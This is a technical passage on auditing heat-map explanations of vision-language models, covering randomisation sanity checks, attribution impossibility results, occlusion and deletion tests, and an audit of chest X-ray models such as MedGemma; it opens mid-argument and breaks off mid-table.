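At $(1,1)$ the sum is 2, which is above the cap, so a tiny change in either input has no effect and both gradients are 0. Occlusion also scores both inputs 0, because $f(0,1)$ and $f(1,0)$ are still 1. IG follows the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The gradient for each input is 1 until halfway along the line, where the sum reaches 1, and 0 after that. Each input therefore scores $1\times0.5=0.5$, and the scores add up to $f(1,1)-f(0,0)=1$. RISE scores each input 1, because the output is 1 whenever the mask keeps that input, whether or not it keeps the other.

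| Method | Cloudy X-ray | Cough | What the score measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | Effect of a tiny change in this input |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | Effect of removing this input alone |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | This input's share of the rise from the baseline |
| RISE | 1 | 1 | Average output when this input is visible |

All four results are correct, but a reader could misunderstand any of them. Removing both signs takes the score from 1 to 0, so the zeros do not mean that the signs played no part. The 0.5 does not mean that removing the X-ray would halve the score. The IG result also depends on the baseline. With a baseline of $(0.5,0.5)$, like a mid-grey image instead of a black one, the output would already be 1 at the start of the line and both scores would be 0.

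### Extra choices in a vision-language model

A VLM usually answers in a sentence, so whoever computes the heat map has to choose which word it explains. In "Yes, there are signs of pneumonia", the word "pneumonia" may be almost fully predictable from the question and the words before it. A map for that word would then show little reliance on the image, even if the image determined the "Yes".

The target can also be a comparison. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) uses a photograph of a dog and a cat, for which an image classifier's logits are 8.14 for basenji, a breed of dog, and 7.59 for Siamese cat. The target is the difference between the two logits, which leaves out anything that raises both equally, such as fur. For a yes/no question, the answer margin likewise leaves out anything that raises the logits for both answers equally.

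*Matryoshka attribution* scores 196 patches in a 14-by-14 grid. To compare its map with pixel-level maps, it adds up the pixel scores within each patch. When converting patches to pixels, software often blurs the squares into smooth areas of colour, which can suggest far more precision than the method has. More seriously, the image encoder mixes information between patches before the language model receives them. The embedding at the lower left lung's position may contain information from a marker in the corner, and a map computed in the language model would colour the lung.

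A model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads has 1,024 raw attention maps for each word it writes. If a developer looks through them and picks one because it highlights the lungs, the map will look plausible, but this is no evidence that it faithfully explains the model's decision.

*Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) makes several such decisions in one analysis. It applies IG to VLMs at the first layer of the language model and explains the logit of the most likely next word. Its baseline combines a black image with padding in place of the user's text, and it computes the integral as a sum of eight steps. It then drops the signs of the scores to compare how much of the total falls on image and text. These choices are all defensible, but a different baseline or target could change the result. The field has not settled on a method either. *Saliency-R1* (2026) compares its own maps on one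 small VLM with those from six alternatives, including Grad-CAM, raw attention and attention rollout.

### Scramble the model and see whether the map changes

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that do not require knowing the correct map. Both rely on the idea that a map explaining what a model has learned should change when the model has learned something else or nothing at all.

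The first test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the layer nearest the output and working down to the input, and computes new maps at each stage. A separate version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others intact. The networks tested included Inception v3, which recognises objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and was randomised in 17 stages. The test was also run on smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing).

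In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks on them. The networks memorised the shuffled labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compared these networks' heat maps with those of normally trained networks. They use the analogy of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If an explanation stays the same when the diagnoses are randomised, it cannot be about the relationship between scans and diagnoses.

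They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. The first two are Spearman rank correlations, which compare the order in which the maps rank the pixels, with and without the signs of the scores. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, and the fourth compares the directions of edges. To calibrate the measures, they compared the gradient maps of 50 images against pure noise, and the average similarity was within 0.002 of zero on all four measures.

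Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed when the weights did. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps showed no change on any of the networks or datasets, however much of the model was random. In a medical example in the appendix, a network trained on X-rays of children's bones produced virtually the same guided backpropagation map after every weight had been randomised. In the test with shuffled labels, the maps from these two methods did change visibly, but they still highlighted most of the digit and would look reasonable to someone who didn't know about the shuffling.

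IG and gradient × input had mixed results. On ImageNet, the outline of a bird was still recognisable after several stages of randomisation. The rank correlation with the original scores stayed high when signs were ignored, but fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised when signs were included. The scores had changed a great deal, mostly by switching between positive and negative, which a map with one colour for "important" doesn't show. Multiplying by the input explains much of this. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers instead of a gradient, the structure of the image still dominated, especially for digits on a black background.

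Whether a method passes the randomisation tests depends partly on the similarity measure. Grad-CAM passed, but its SSIM scores on ImageNet were in the same high cluster as those of the two methods that failed.

### Why the maps resemble edges

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness, using no training data and no information from any model. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with several heat maps and found a striking resemblance, especially for guided backpropagation and its relatives. The edges often coincided with the object that the network had named, so a person could easily accept the edge detector's output as an explanation of the network's decision.

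The paper uses a tiny network with a single 3-by-3 filter, a ReLU and a sum to explain why edges appear on the heat map even if the filter is random. In an evenly coloured region, neighbouring ReLU units are either all active or all inactive, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, some units are active and others are not, so the gradient differs from its surroundings. The edges on the map therefore come from the architecture and the image. The same may be true in deeper networks, though the paper only suggests this.

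This explains how the heat map in the earlier example could highlight ribs and lung borders. A map can outline anatomy without using any information about pneumonia, and nobody can tell by eye whether a trained model contributed anything to it.

### The task may be to blame

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result may reflect the choice of images. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a random network and a trained one might well both respond most to the digit. The two networks' maps could then be similar and both be correct.

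To separate the method from the task, they built tasks in which a trained network should use something that an untrained one has no reason to single out. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise the damaged ones. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. Both reached 99% accuracy. They also paired small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only the object from one group of classes determine the label. The network was about 77% accurate on this task.

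Guided backpropagation passed the randomisation tests on these tasks. Its maps highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one, much like the plain gradient's maps. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the tests give no reason to prefer either method.

Their evidence consists mainly of example maps, without a numerical comparison across many images. It refutes the claim that guided backpropagation can never depend on what a model has learned, but it is less useful for judging a particular map. If a trained and an untrained model produce the same map for a chest X-ray, that map cannot help a radiologist tell the models apart, whether the method or the task is responsible. Failing the test should therefore rule out the map for that task, but not necessarily the method for every task. Because the result may depend on the task, a hospital also has reason to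 run the test on its own images instead of relying on a result from ImageNet.

### A noisy map can pass, and a good one can look bad

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) give the most detailed criticism of the randomisation test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They noticed that it ranked methods very differently from tests that hide highlighted regions. When they blurred the highlighted regions of 1,000 ImageNet images, guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients and IG, despite its poor result under randomisation. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network in proportion to each unit's contribution.

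One cause is the similarity measure. For two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM multiplies two factors in each small window:

$$\frac{c_1+2\,m_A m_B}{c_1+m_A^2+m_B^2}\times\frac{c_2+2\operatorname{cov}(A,B)}{c_2+v_A+v_B}.$$

The $m$ terms are averages, the $v$ terms are variances, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants, and $\operatorname{cov}(A,B)$ is the covariance, which is positive if the two maps rise and fall together. If one map is pure noise, the covariance is about zero, and the second factor is close to zero as long as $c_2$ is small compared with the variances. Low similarity counts as success in this test, so noise gets nearly the best possible score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise to some extent, which gives gradient maps an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

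The other cause is that scrambling from the top leaves much of the model unchanged. Suppose the network is $f(x)=g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the untouched lower part and $g$ is the scrambled upper part. If $\phi$ does not respond to the surface of a lake, no choice of $g$ can make the network respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the lake colourless before and after scrambling. When Binder and colleagues scrambled the upper layers of VGG-16, an image classifier, the LRP maps still showed the lake and grass as irrelevant and still highlighted the outline of a fish and the features of a face.

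Strong signals also tend to survive scrambling. Binder and colleagues compare a group of strong activations with a group of weak ones that both feed into the same unit through random weights. If the strong ones are at least $K$ times larger, the probability that the weak group contributes more to a positive total than the strong group is at most

$$P(Z\ge K),\qquad Z\sim\text{Cauchy}\big(0,\ \gamma=\sqrt{n_{\text{weak}}/n_{\text{strong}}}\big),$$

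where $n$ is the number of activations in each group. With equal numbers and a tenfold difference in strength, this comes to about 3%. Regions that strongly activate the lower layers will therefore usually dominate the scrambled model as well.

Skip connections have a similar effect. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one layer of ResNet-34, which has skip connections, the logits of its 1,000 classes still correlated clearly with the original ones. A heat map that changed completely would have been wrong, because the model's output had only partly changed. Transformers have skip connections around every attention layer, so the same caution applies to VLMs.

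Binder and colleagues accept that randomising a model's weights should change the heat map. They object to ranking explanation methods by how much the map changes, and recommend using the test only to check whether it changes at all.

### Text gives different results from images

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, repeated the test on BERT, a language model they had trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They compared IG with and without the factor $x_j-x'_j$. On images, the factor made a large difference. Without it, the maps of a scrambled Inception network looked random from about the third layer on, and their SSIM with the originals was almost half that of maps made with the factor.

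On text, both versions changed as soon as the first layer was random, and the median similarity with the original scores was close to zero. Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute this to the software adding up scores across a word's embedding, which it does because the embedding has hundreds of dimensions that mean nothing to a reader. The positive and negative values largely cancel out, so any pattern that came from the input is largely lost. The main comparisons use single examples, with checks on ten, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

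This matters for multimodal explanations because one method may be used to explain both the text and the image. An IG map of the words can pass the randomisation test while an IG map of the pixels keeps the outline of the lungs, so the auditor needs to test the two separately. The same reasoning suggests that IG on image embeddings inside the language model should behave more like IG on text, since the software adds up those scores too. None of these experiments used a VLM, so this is worth checking.

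### How researchers use the test now

Recent work still uses the randomisation test but gives it less weight. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, still lists it as a measure of faithfulness. It also describes a modification by Hedström and colleagues, who make the results more stable by averaging them over noisy copies of each input. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the objections of Binder and colleagues and uses the test as one diagnostic among several. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of those objections. It compares maps after scrambling the whole network, which also avoids most of the problem of intact lower layers.

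*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) is a good current example of the test's proper use. Its maps can look like the output of an edge detector, so the study checks whether they are. On 100 ImageNet images, maps from the trained network and a fully random one had an average correlation of 0.278. The regions they selected had an overlap of only 0.042, where 1 would mean identical regions. The maps evidently depend on the trained weights.

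The choice of measure remains the main source of confusion. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests several methods on an image model for medical scans and compares the maps by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps have the same proportions. The model's built-in map had a similarity of 0.963 after scrambling, which looks like a clear failure by this measure, but the top tenth of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. RISE had a cosine similarity of almost 1, although its ranking of patches also changed.

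If two patches score 0.50 and 0.52 on one heat map and 0.52 and 0.50 on another, their order is reversed, yet the cosine similarity between the maps is 0.999. Maps with only positive scores and little contrast nearly always have a high cosine similarity. Because software stretches the colour scale, viewers see the small differences between scores and not the large part they have in common. Comparing ranks is therefore closer to what viewers see.

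For a VLM, the auditor should scramble the whole model, keep the target fixed and compare how the patches rank before and after. The target could be the answer margin, since the scrambled model will write nonsense. Scrambling only the output layer is pointless for raw attention and rollout, because their maps do not depend on it. The auditor should run the same procedure on an edge detector and a map of random noise as controls. The edge detector must fail, while freshly generated noise should pass, which shows that a pass is weak evidence that a map is faithful. The test with shuffled labels requires new training, so it is realistic mainly for a model that the hospital has adapted to its own data.

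### Passing does not make a map correct

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient. They are necessary only in the sense that the map must depend on the model somehow. Passing them does not show that the map depends on the model in the right way, because the tests never compare the map with what the model uses.

In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021) built models whose reasoning they knew, so that they could compare heat maps with it. Their images are 64 pixels square and contain up to three white objects on a black background: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. The researchers chose which objects determined the label, trained a network, and checked on new images that changing each object affected the answer as intended. A good map should put more than half of its total score on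 the objects that mattered.

In the two simplest tasks, a single object determined the answer. Most methods did reasonably well on average, but plain gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation did not. Plain gradients had passed the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues. Even with the better methods, scores shifted towards irrelevant objects as more of them appeared in the image.

Five harder tasks used rules that combined conditions, such as "answer 1 only if both boxes are present" or "use the letter unless the large box is there". All the methods did worse on these. Only a version of LRP succeeded on every type of image in a task, and it did so on just one of the five. IG was among the best methods, but its maps highlighted almost every object regardless of the rule, so a viewer could not have worked out which rule the network followed. The results were even worse when Kim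 and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums.

The experiments use toy images and small networks, and Kim and colleagues suggest treating the results as a rough upper limit on how well the methods will do in practice. The harder tasks are the relevant ones for multimodal models because the meaning of one input often depends on the other. We have little reason to trust a method to explain how a model combines an X-ray and a note if it cannot show that two boxes matter jointly.

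### What attribution scores cannot reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit that better software cannot remove. It applies to methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and its average at the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. IG has both properties, as does SHAP, the standard software for Shapley values.

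A model with one input shows the problem. Completeness then leaves no freedom, and the score has to be $f(x)-f(x')$. Take $x=1$ and the baseline $x'=0$, and consider these models:

$$f_1(x)=x,\qquad f_2(x)=\min(2x,1),\qquad f_3(x)=\min(4x,\ 3-2x).$$

All three functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at $x=1$, so each gets a score of 1. But a small increase in $x$ raises the output of $f_1$, leaves $f_2$ unchanged and lowers the output of $f_3$. The score accurately measures the total change from the baseline but gives no information about how the model behaves near the actual case.

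The theorem extends this to any number of inputs. Suppose an auditor wants to decide between two descriptions of how the output depends on $x_j$ near the case in question, such as "a watermark has no effect" and "a watermark raises the score". The auditor sees only the attribution scores. Let specificity be the probability of correctly accepting the first description, and sensitivity the probability of correctly accepting the second, each for the least favourable model that fits the description. Then for any rule that the auditor might use,

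$$\text{specificity}\ \le\ 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss, with a specificity and sensitivity of 0.5, reaches this limit. For any behaviour near the case and any desired score, the proof constructs a model that has both. This model behaves as required near the case, then bends outside that neighbourhood, towards the baseline, to produce the desired score. The proof requires a class of models flexible enough to bend in this way, such as ordinary neural networks, and a baseline that includes inputs outside the neighbourhood of the case.

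A positive score therefore does not guarantee that more of the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero does not guarantee that the feature is irrelevant. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers interpreted Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured benefit of a treatment.

The theorem covers the worst case, so the scores might be more reliable on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three datasets of small images, training ten networks for each. They checked whether the scores could predict which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to a feature. SHAP and IG performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model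 around one case, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method performed close to chance on images.

The image results deserve some caution because each "feature" was a single pixel and the experiments sampled ten of them per image, whereas people read a heat map by its larger regions. The theorem also extends to groups of features. It does not cover plain gradients, Grad-CAM, attention maps, occlusion or RISE, which lack one or both properties. The gradient does measure the exact effect of a sufficiently small change, but radiologists are rarely asking about changes that small.

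Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs until the answer is clear. They prove that this works if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, though it can take many runs. For a watermark of ten pixels, detecting whether a 5% change in their values moves the output by more than 1% takes roughly 20,000 runs to reach a sensitivity above 90%, with no false alarms. Most of those runs are needed to search every combination of small changes. Two runs are enough for the much narrower question of whether the model's answer stays the same when one specific patch is covered in one specific way.

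## Test a heat map by changing the image

An auditor can check a heat map by covering parts of the image, running the model again, and comparing the changes in its answer with the colours on the map.

### Build a causal map

The auditor first builds a causal map by occlusion, as in the previous section, and then judges other maps against it. Each patch's score is how much the answer margin falls when the auditor covers that patch of the intact image.

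The margin should be the log probability of the model's answer minus that of the other answer. If the model answered "no", the margin is $\log p(\text{no})-\log p(\text{yes})$. Reversing the order would give negative scores to the patches that supported the answer. A 16 by 16 grid of patches takes 257 runs per image, so 200 images take 51,400 runs.

Heat and margin have different units, so the auditor compares only the order in which the two maps rank the patches. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the orders match, −1 if they are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, it is

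$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between patch $j$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of patches. Suppose a model reports pneumonia with a margin of 2.0 on an X-ray divided into just four patches:

| Patch | Heat | Margin when hidden | Causal change | Heat rank | Causal rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upper left | 0.60 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 |
| Upper right | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2 | 4 |
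| Lower left | 0.15 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 3 | 1 |
| Lower right | 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 4 | 2 |

Every rank differs by 2, so the squared differences add up to 16 and $\rho=1-96/60=-0.6$. Hiding the reddest patch removes only 0.1 of the margin, while hiding one of the bluer patches removes almost half of it. But four patches are too few to judge the map. Five of the 24 possible orders give −0.6 or lower, so a randomly coloured map would do at least this badly about a fifth of the time. The auditor needs an average over a few hundred images.

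A fine grid creates a different problem, because the correlation gives the many patches that hardly matter as much weight as the few that do. Suppose only ten of 256 patches affect the answer, and the small scores of the rest are noise. A heat map that picked out those ten and ranked the rest at random would get a correlation of only about 0.11, and one that picked out five of them would get about 0.05. A correlation close to zero is therefore weak evidence against a map, and the auditor should also run a test that focuses on the hottest patches.

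### Hide the hottest region and a random one

In a deletion test, the auditor hides the part of the image that the map marks as hottest, perhaps a tenth of the whole, and records the change in the answer. The auditor then does the same with random regions of equal size. In the four-patch example, the map fails this test because hiding the hottest patch lowers the margin by 0.1, while hiding a random patch lowers it by 0.35 on average.

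Researchers often repeat this for every share $k$ of the image and report the area under the resulting curve. They pair it with an insertion test, which starts from a blank image and restores the hottest parts:

$$\text{deletion}=\int_0^1 f(x_{\setminus k})\,dk,\qquad \text{insertion}=\int_0^1 f(x_{k})\,dk.$$

Here $f$ is the probability of the original answer, $x_{\setminus k}$ is the image without its hottest share $k$, and $x_k$ contains only that share. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Both scores are hard to interpret without a random map's scores for comparison, because the probability of some answers falls sharply when any part of the image is removed, while that of others hardly changes almost regardless of what is removed.

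Random regions are an easy control to beat. Many of them cover a shoulder or the empty background, so a map that coloured every patient's lower lungs would do better than chance without containing any information about the individual patient. A heat map from a different patient is a stricter control. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) reports an extreme case of a map that barely changes between images, from networks trained to classify defects on semiconductor wafers. For one network, Grad-CAM put nearly the same red blob in the upper left corner of every wafer, whatever the defect, although the network's average accuracy across the classes was 90%.

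### The cover can change the answer too

Hiding a patch, like using a blank image, can change the answer simply because the training data contained nothing similar. Hooker and colleagues raised this objection and proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They covered the highlighted pixels in both the training and test images, trained a new network on the result, and measured how much accuracy it lost. Because the new network was trained on covered images, any loss should come from the missing information. But the new network is a different model and may learn to use evidence that the original did not use. Few auditors could retrain a VLM with billions of weights.

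Covering random regions for comparison helps, because both images then contain a strange patch. It doesn't fully solve the problem, since the same patch can look like different things in different places. Clear lung is dark on an X-ray and pneumonia makes it paler, so a mid-grey square over healthy lung may look like a new cloudy area, and the model would then react to what the auditor added.

The choice of cover can even reverse a result. Jia and colleagues compared four kinds of image classifier, each paired with a suitable type of heat map. When they replaced the highlighted pixels with zeros, attention rollout on a small transformer got a deletion score of 0.211 (lower is better), while Grad-CAM on the other three networks scored between 0.432 and 0.525. When they blurred the pixels instead, the order of the networks reversed. They tested only image-only models on tiny 64-by-64 images,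 but there is no obvious reason why VLMs would avoid the same effect. An auditor should use at least two covers, such as grey and blur, and rely on a comparison only if it holds for all of them.

### An audit of chest X-ray models

Sadanandan and Behzadan applied these tests to medical VLMs. They tested the original MedGemma-4B and two versions trained further to answer reworded questions more consistently. The extra training changed five of the language model's layers in the "targeted" version and all 34 in the "full" version. They also tested LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model; Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model; and CheXagent, a chest X-ray specialist. They used two ordinary image classifiers trained on chest X-rays, DenseNet121 and ResNet50, as controls that should pass.

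The audit had three parts. The first compared the hottest areas with boxes that radiologists had drawn around findings in 637 cases from PadChest, a public X-ray collection. The second used more precise outlines, or masks, of ten kinds of finding in 643 cases from CheXlocalize. The third, again on PadChest, built causal maps by covering each patch with grey. Parts of the audit were repeated on 300 questions from another collection, VinDr-CXR.

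By Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, only the causal maps test faithfulness, while the boxes and masks test plausibility.

MedGemma's attention maps were not even plausible by the box test. The original model's maps overlapped less with the true boxes (0.037) than with shifted boxes (0.042), boxes of random size (0.048) or random boxes far from the finding (0.052). Averaging the attention over different groups of layers did not help.

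The best VLM map had 21.4% of its colour inside the radiologist's outline. Findings are often small, so a low percentage doesn't necessarily mean the map is wrong. When the researchers shuffled the maps, the figure was 6.6 percentage points lower, so the best map did contain some information about location. The hottest point fell inside the outline in up to 51% of cases when they multiplied attention by its gradient, and in almost none when they used attention rollout.

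The causal maps gave these results:

| Model | Correlation of attention with causal map, PadChest | The same, VinDr-CXR | Share of causal map in PadChest boxes | Share of attention in PadChest boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | +0.061 | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| MedGemma, targeted | −0.050 | +0.061 | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| MedGemma, full | −0.168 | +0.053 | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | not reported | 3.1% | 19.8% |
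| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | not reported | 0.5% | 6.6% |

LLaVA-RAD has the only positive correlation on PadChest, but, as mentioned earlier, it almost always gave the same answer from text alone. Hiding patches barely affected its output, so its attention was correlated with the ranking of very small changes. An auditor who looked only at the correlations would conclude that LLaVA-RAD has the best heat maps, even though it hardly uses the image.

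The last two columns show that a heat map can understate or overstate how much a model relies on the areas inside the boxes. MedGemma relied on those areas more than its attention suggests, so its heat maps make it look worse than it is. Qwen3-VL had almost a fifth of its attention inside the boxes but only 3% of its causal map. A radiologist would find Qwen3-VL's heat map more reassuring, although the highlighted findings had little effect on its answers.

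Other types of heat map did no better. Sadanandan and Behzadan compared six of them with the size of each change, ignoring its direction. For the original MedGemma, the correlations were −0.263 for raw attention, −0.257 for rollout, −0.243 for attention times gradient, −0.276 for integrated gradients, +0.010 for RISE and −0.059 for Winsor-CAM, which is related to Grad-CAM.

CheXagent's attention weights are unavailable, so the researchers covered the area a radiologist had boxed and compared the effect with that of covering a random region of the same size. On PadChest, the extra effect was 0.038, which could be chance. On VinDr-CXR, it was 0.568 with a grey cover and 0.692 with blur. A medical VLM can evidently base its answer on the right part of the image, at least for some data, whatever its heat map looks like.

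### How far to trust the audit

The negative correlations are too small and unstable to show that attention tends to be lower on the important patches. On VinDr-CXR they became slightly positive, and when the changes kept their signs, the correlations always stayed between −0.17 and +0.14. Values of 0.05 to 0.06 are about what a map in the earlier example would get if it found half of the important patches. A safer reading is that attention gives very little information about which patches the answer depends on.

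The RISE result casts doubt on the causal maps. RISE also hides parts of the image, so its maps should resemble the causal maps, which are made by hiding patches, but the correlation was close to zero. Sadanandan and Behzadan explain that the models barely respond to random masking, which leaves the RISE maps almost uniform. If the models also respond only faintly to a single hidden patch, much of the order in the causal maps could be noise. To test how repeatable each causal map is, one could build it twice, covering the patches with something different each time, and correlate the two versions.

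The grey cover is a particular concern on X-rays, for the reason given above. But the researchers also tried other covers and found no positive correlation with any of them, so grey alone probably did not cause the poor results on PadChest. CheXagent's result also became stronger with blur.

Sadanandan and Behzadan state that the two control classifiers, DenseNet121 and ResNet50, pass all three parts of the audit, but they report occlusion results only for VLMs. Without a correlation for either classifier, readers can't tell whether a good heat map would have scored well on the occlusion test, the only part that tests faithfulness.

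On the masks, both classifiers clearly beat their shuffled maps, but one had only 20.9% of its colour inside the outlines, slightly less than the best VLM map. In a separate insertion test, DenseNet121's maps scored 0.690, against 0.666 for random maps. This gain of 0.024 is statistically solid but small, and it equals the paper's upper limit for the effects in all five VLMs. Because the control passed so narrowly, the VLMs' failure is not very informative.

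### Ask the model about one strip at a time

*AnswerMap* reaches a similar verdict on attention with photographs and proposes a replacement. It cuts the image into $K$ horizontal and $K$ vertical strips, shows the model each strip alone, and asks whether the thing in question is present. The score of a cell is the product of the two probabilities of "yes":

$$M_{ij}=p_i^{\text{row}}\,p_j^{\text{column}}.$$

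The method scores each cell by multiplying the model's scores for its row and column. If the model gives 0.9 for a row and 0.8 for a column, the cell where they cross gets 0.72. If the column gets only 0.1, the cell gets 0.09. An 8-by-8 map takes 16 runs, compared with 65 for occlusion. The method needs only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so it also works on some closed models, including GPT-6-sol.

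Multiplying rows by columns can make the map colour areas of an X-ray that contain no finding. If the upper left and lower right of the lungs are cloudy, the map also colours the upper right and lower left, because each shares a row with one cloudy area and a column with the other.

The method's creators tested it in two ways. In the agreement test, the model points to the object in question, and the score is the probability that the map ranks that spot above a random one. In the deletion test, they covered the hottest 8 of 64 cells with grey and counted how many correct answers changed. They used TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, and GQA, which asks about objects and how they relate. The main model was Qwen3-VL-4B.

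| Map | Agreement (chance is 0.5) | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strips, 8 by 8 | 0.824 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Relevancy (Chefer and colleagues) | 0.656 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.380 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention rollout | 0.457 | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

The agreement test suits the new method because both test where the model locates something. Agreement shows that the two locations are consistent, but it doesn't show what produced the model's answer. A pneumonia model that based its answer entirely on the doctor's note might still recognise cloudy lungs in a strip, and the map would colour them.

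The deletion test is fairer, and the strips have only a small advantage over ordinary occlusion on it. On three other models, the strips changed 51.1%, 45.8% and 50.4% of the answers on TextVQA, while occlusion changed 50.3%, 45.0% and 50.0%. The strips' main benefit is needing only a quarter as many runs.

*AnswerMap* concludes that attention fails both tests, but its results are more mixed. On TextVQA, hiding the most attended cells changed more than twice as many answers as hiding random ones. On the 8-billion-weight version of the same model, attention's best layer also had an agreement score of 0.634, well above chance. Hiding cells with blur instead of grey barely changed any of the TextVQA figures.

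Auditors should be cautious about interpreting changed answers, because hiding part of an image can affect an answer that did not need that part. On some TextVQA questions, the model kept its answer when the whole image was missing. Hiding the region that the strips picked out still changed 22.0% of those answers, compared with 2.4% for random regions. A partly covered sign can evidently mislead a model that would have guessed correctly without seeing the sign.

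### Why attention goes to empty places

Part of the explanation is attention sinks, positions that draw a lot of attention without affecting the answer. The attention weights in each row must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when nothing is relevant to the head. Kang and colleagues described such positions in VLMs in *See What You Are Told* (2025), and *AnswerMap* attributes the low agreement scores to them. The centre of the model's attention map stayed in nearly the same place wherever the model pointed in the photograph.

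Sinks make a heat map misleading, because the reddest patch may be background whose removal would not change the answer. An auditor can easily detect them by asking several different questions about the same image and checking whether the same patches stay red.

Averaging over all heads may also hide the useful ones. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) identifies a small set of heads that find the object mentioned in a request. In its examples, a map of only the top 20 of these heads shows attention on the right object, and a map without them shows little attention there. Switching the heads off also makes the model draw its box in the wrong place. This is evidence that the heads matter for locating objects, but not that they would explain a decision whose answer isn't a location, such as a diagnosis.

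Even when a model attends to the right region, it may not have used it. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that the deeper layers of VLMs often focus on the evidence for the correct answer while the model answers wrongly. In such a case, a heat map from one of those layers would highlight the correct evidence, and a reader would naturally conclude that the model had misread it.

### When the same evidence appears twice

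Hiding one patch at a time can miss evidence that appears in more than one place, whatever is used to cover the patch. If either of two cloudy lungs is enough for a diagnosis, hiding part of one doesn't change the answer, so the causal map is blank. Occlusion scored both signs 0 for the same reason in the earlier model that needed only one of them. The auditor can find such cases by hiding groups of patches, and by running an insertion test, in which either lung alone should restore the answer.

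The text may also repeat the evidence in the image, as when the note already mentions pneumonia. Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, argue that this makes ordinary deletion and insertion tests unreliable for VLMs. When the model can answer from the text alone, the deletion curve stays flat for every heat map, including a perfect one. The insertion curve starts at its maximum, so even a random map gets a perfect score.

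Their example is the question "Is there a tennis racket?". When they hid the area inside a box that a person had drawn around the racket, the model's confidence hardly changed. They treat the box as a perfect explanation that wrongly gets a low score on the test. But the box shows where the racket is, and the model may have answered from the wording or from the tennis court. In that case, a heat map highlighting the racket would be plausible but unfaithful, and its low score on the deletion test would be correct. Running the model without the image, as described earlier, helps to separate these possibilities.

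Ky and colleagues also ranked heat-map methods twice, first by hiding parts of the image and then by hiding words. The two rankings were unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.06. A method that does well on the X-ray may therefore do badly on the note, so the auditor has to test both.

Their alternative measures whether the highlighted patches and words matter together. At each step it hides the hottest patches $I_k$, the hottest words $T_k$, or both, and computes

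$$f(I\setminus I_k,\,T\setminus T_k)-f(I\setminus I_k,\,T)-f(I,\,T\setminus T_k)+f(I,T).$$

This is the same calculation as the cross-modal interaction $I$ from the earlier comparison of two pneumonia models. The final score averages it over many values of $k$, together with a matching version that adds the parts to an empty input. With ten steps, the score takes 62 runs per case.

Ky and colleagues tested eight methods and a random baseline on three VLMs and three sets of questions. The average scores were:

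| Method | Score |
| --- | --- |
| AttnLRP (LRP adapted to transformers) | 0.102 |
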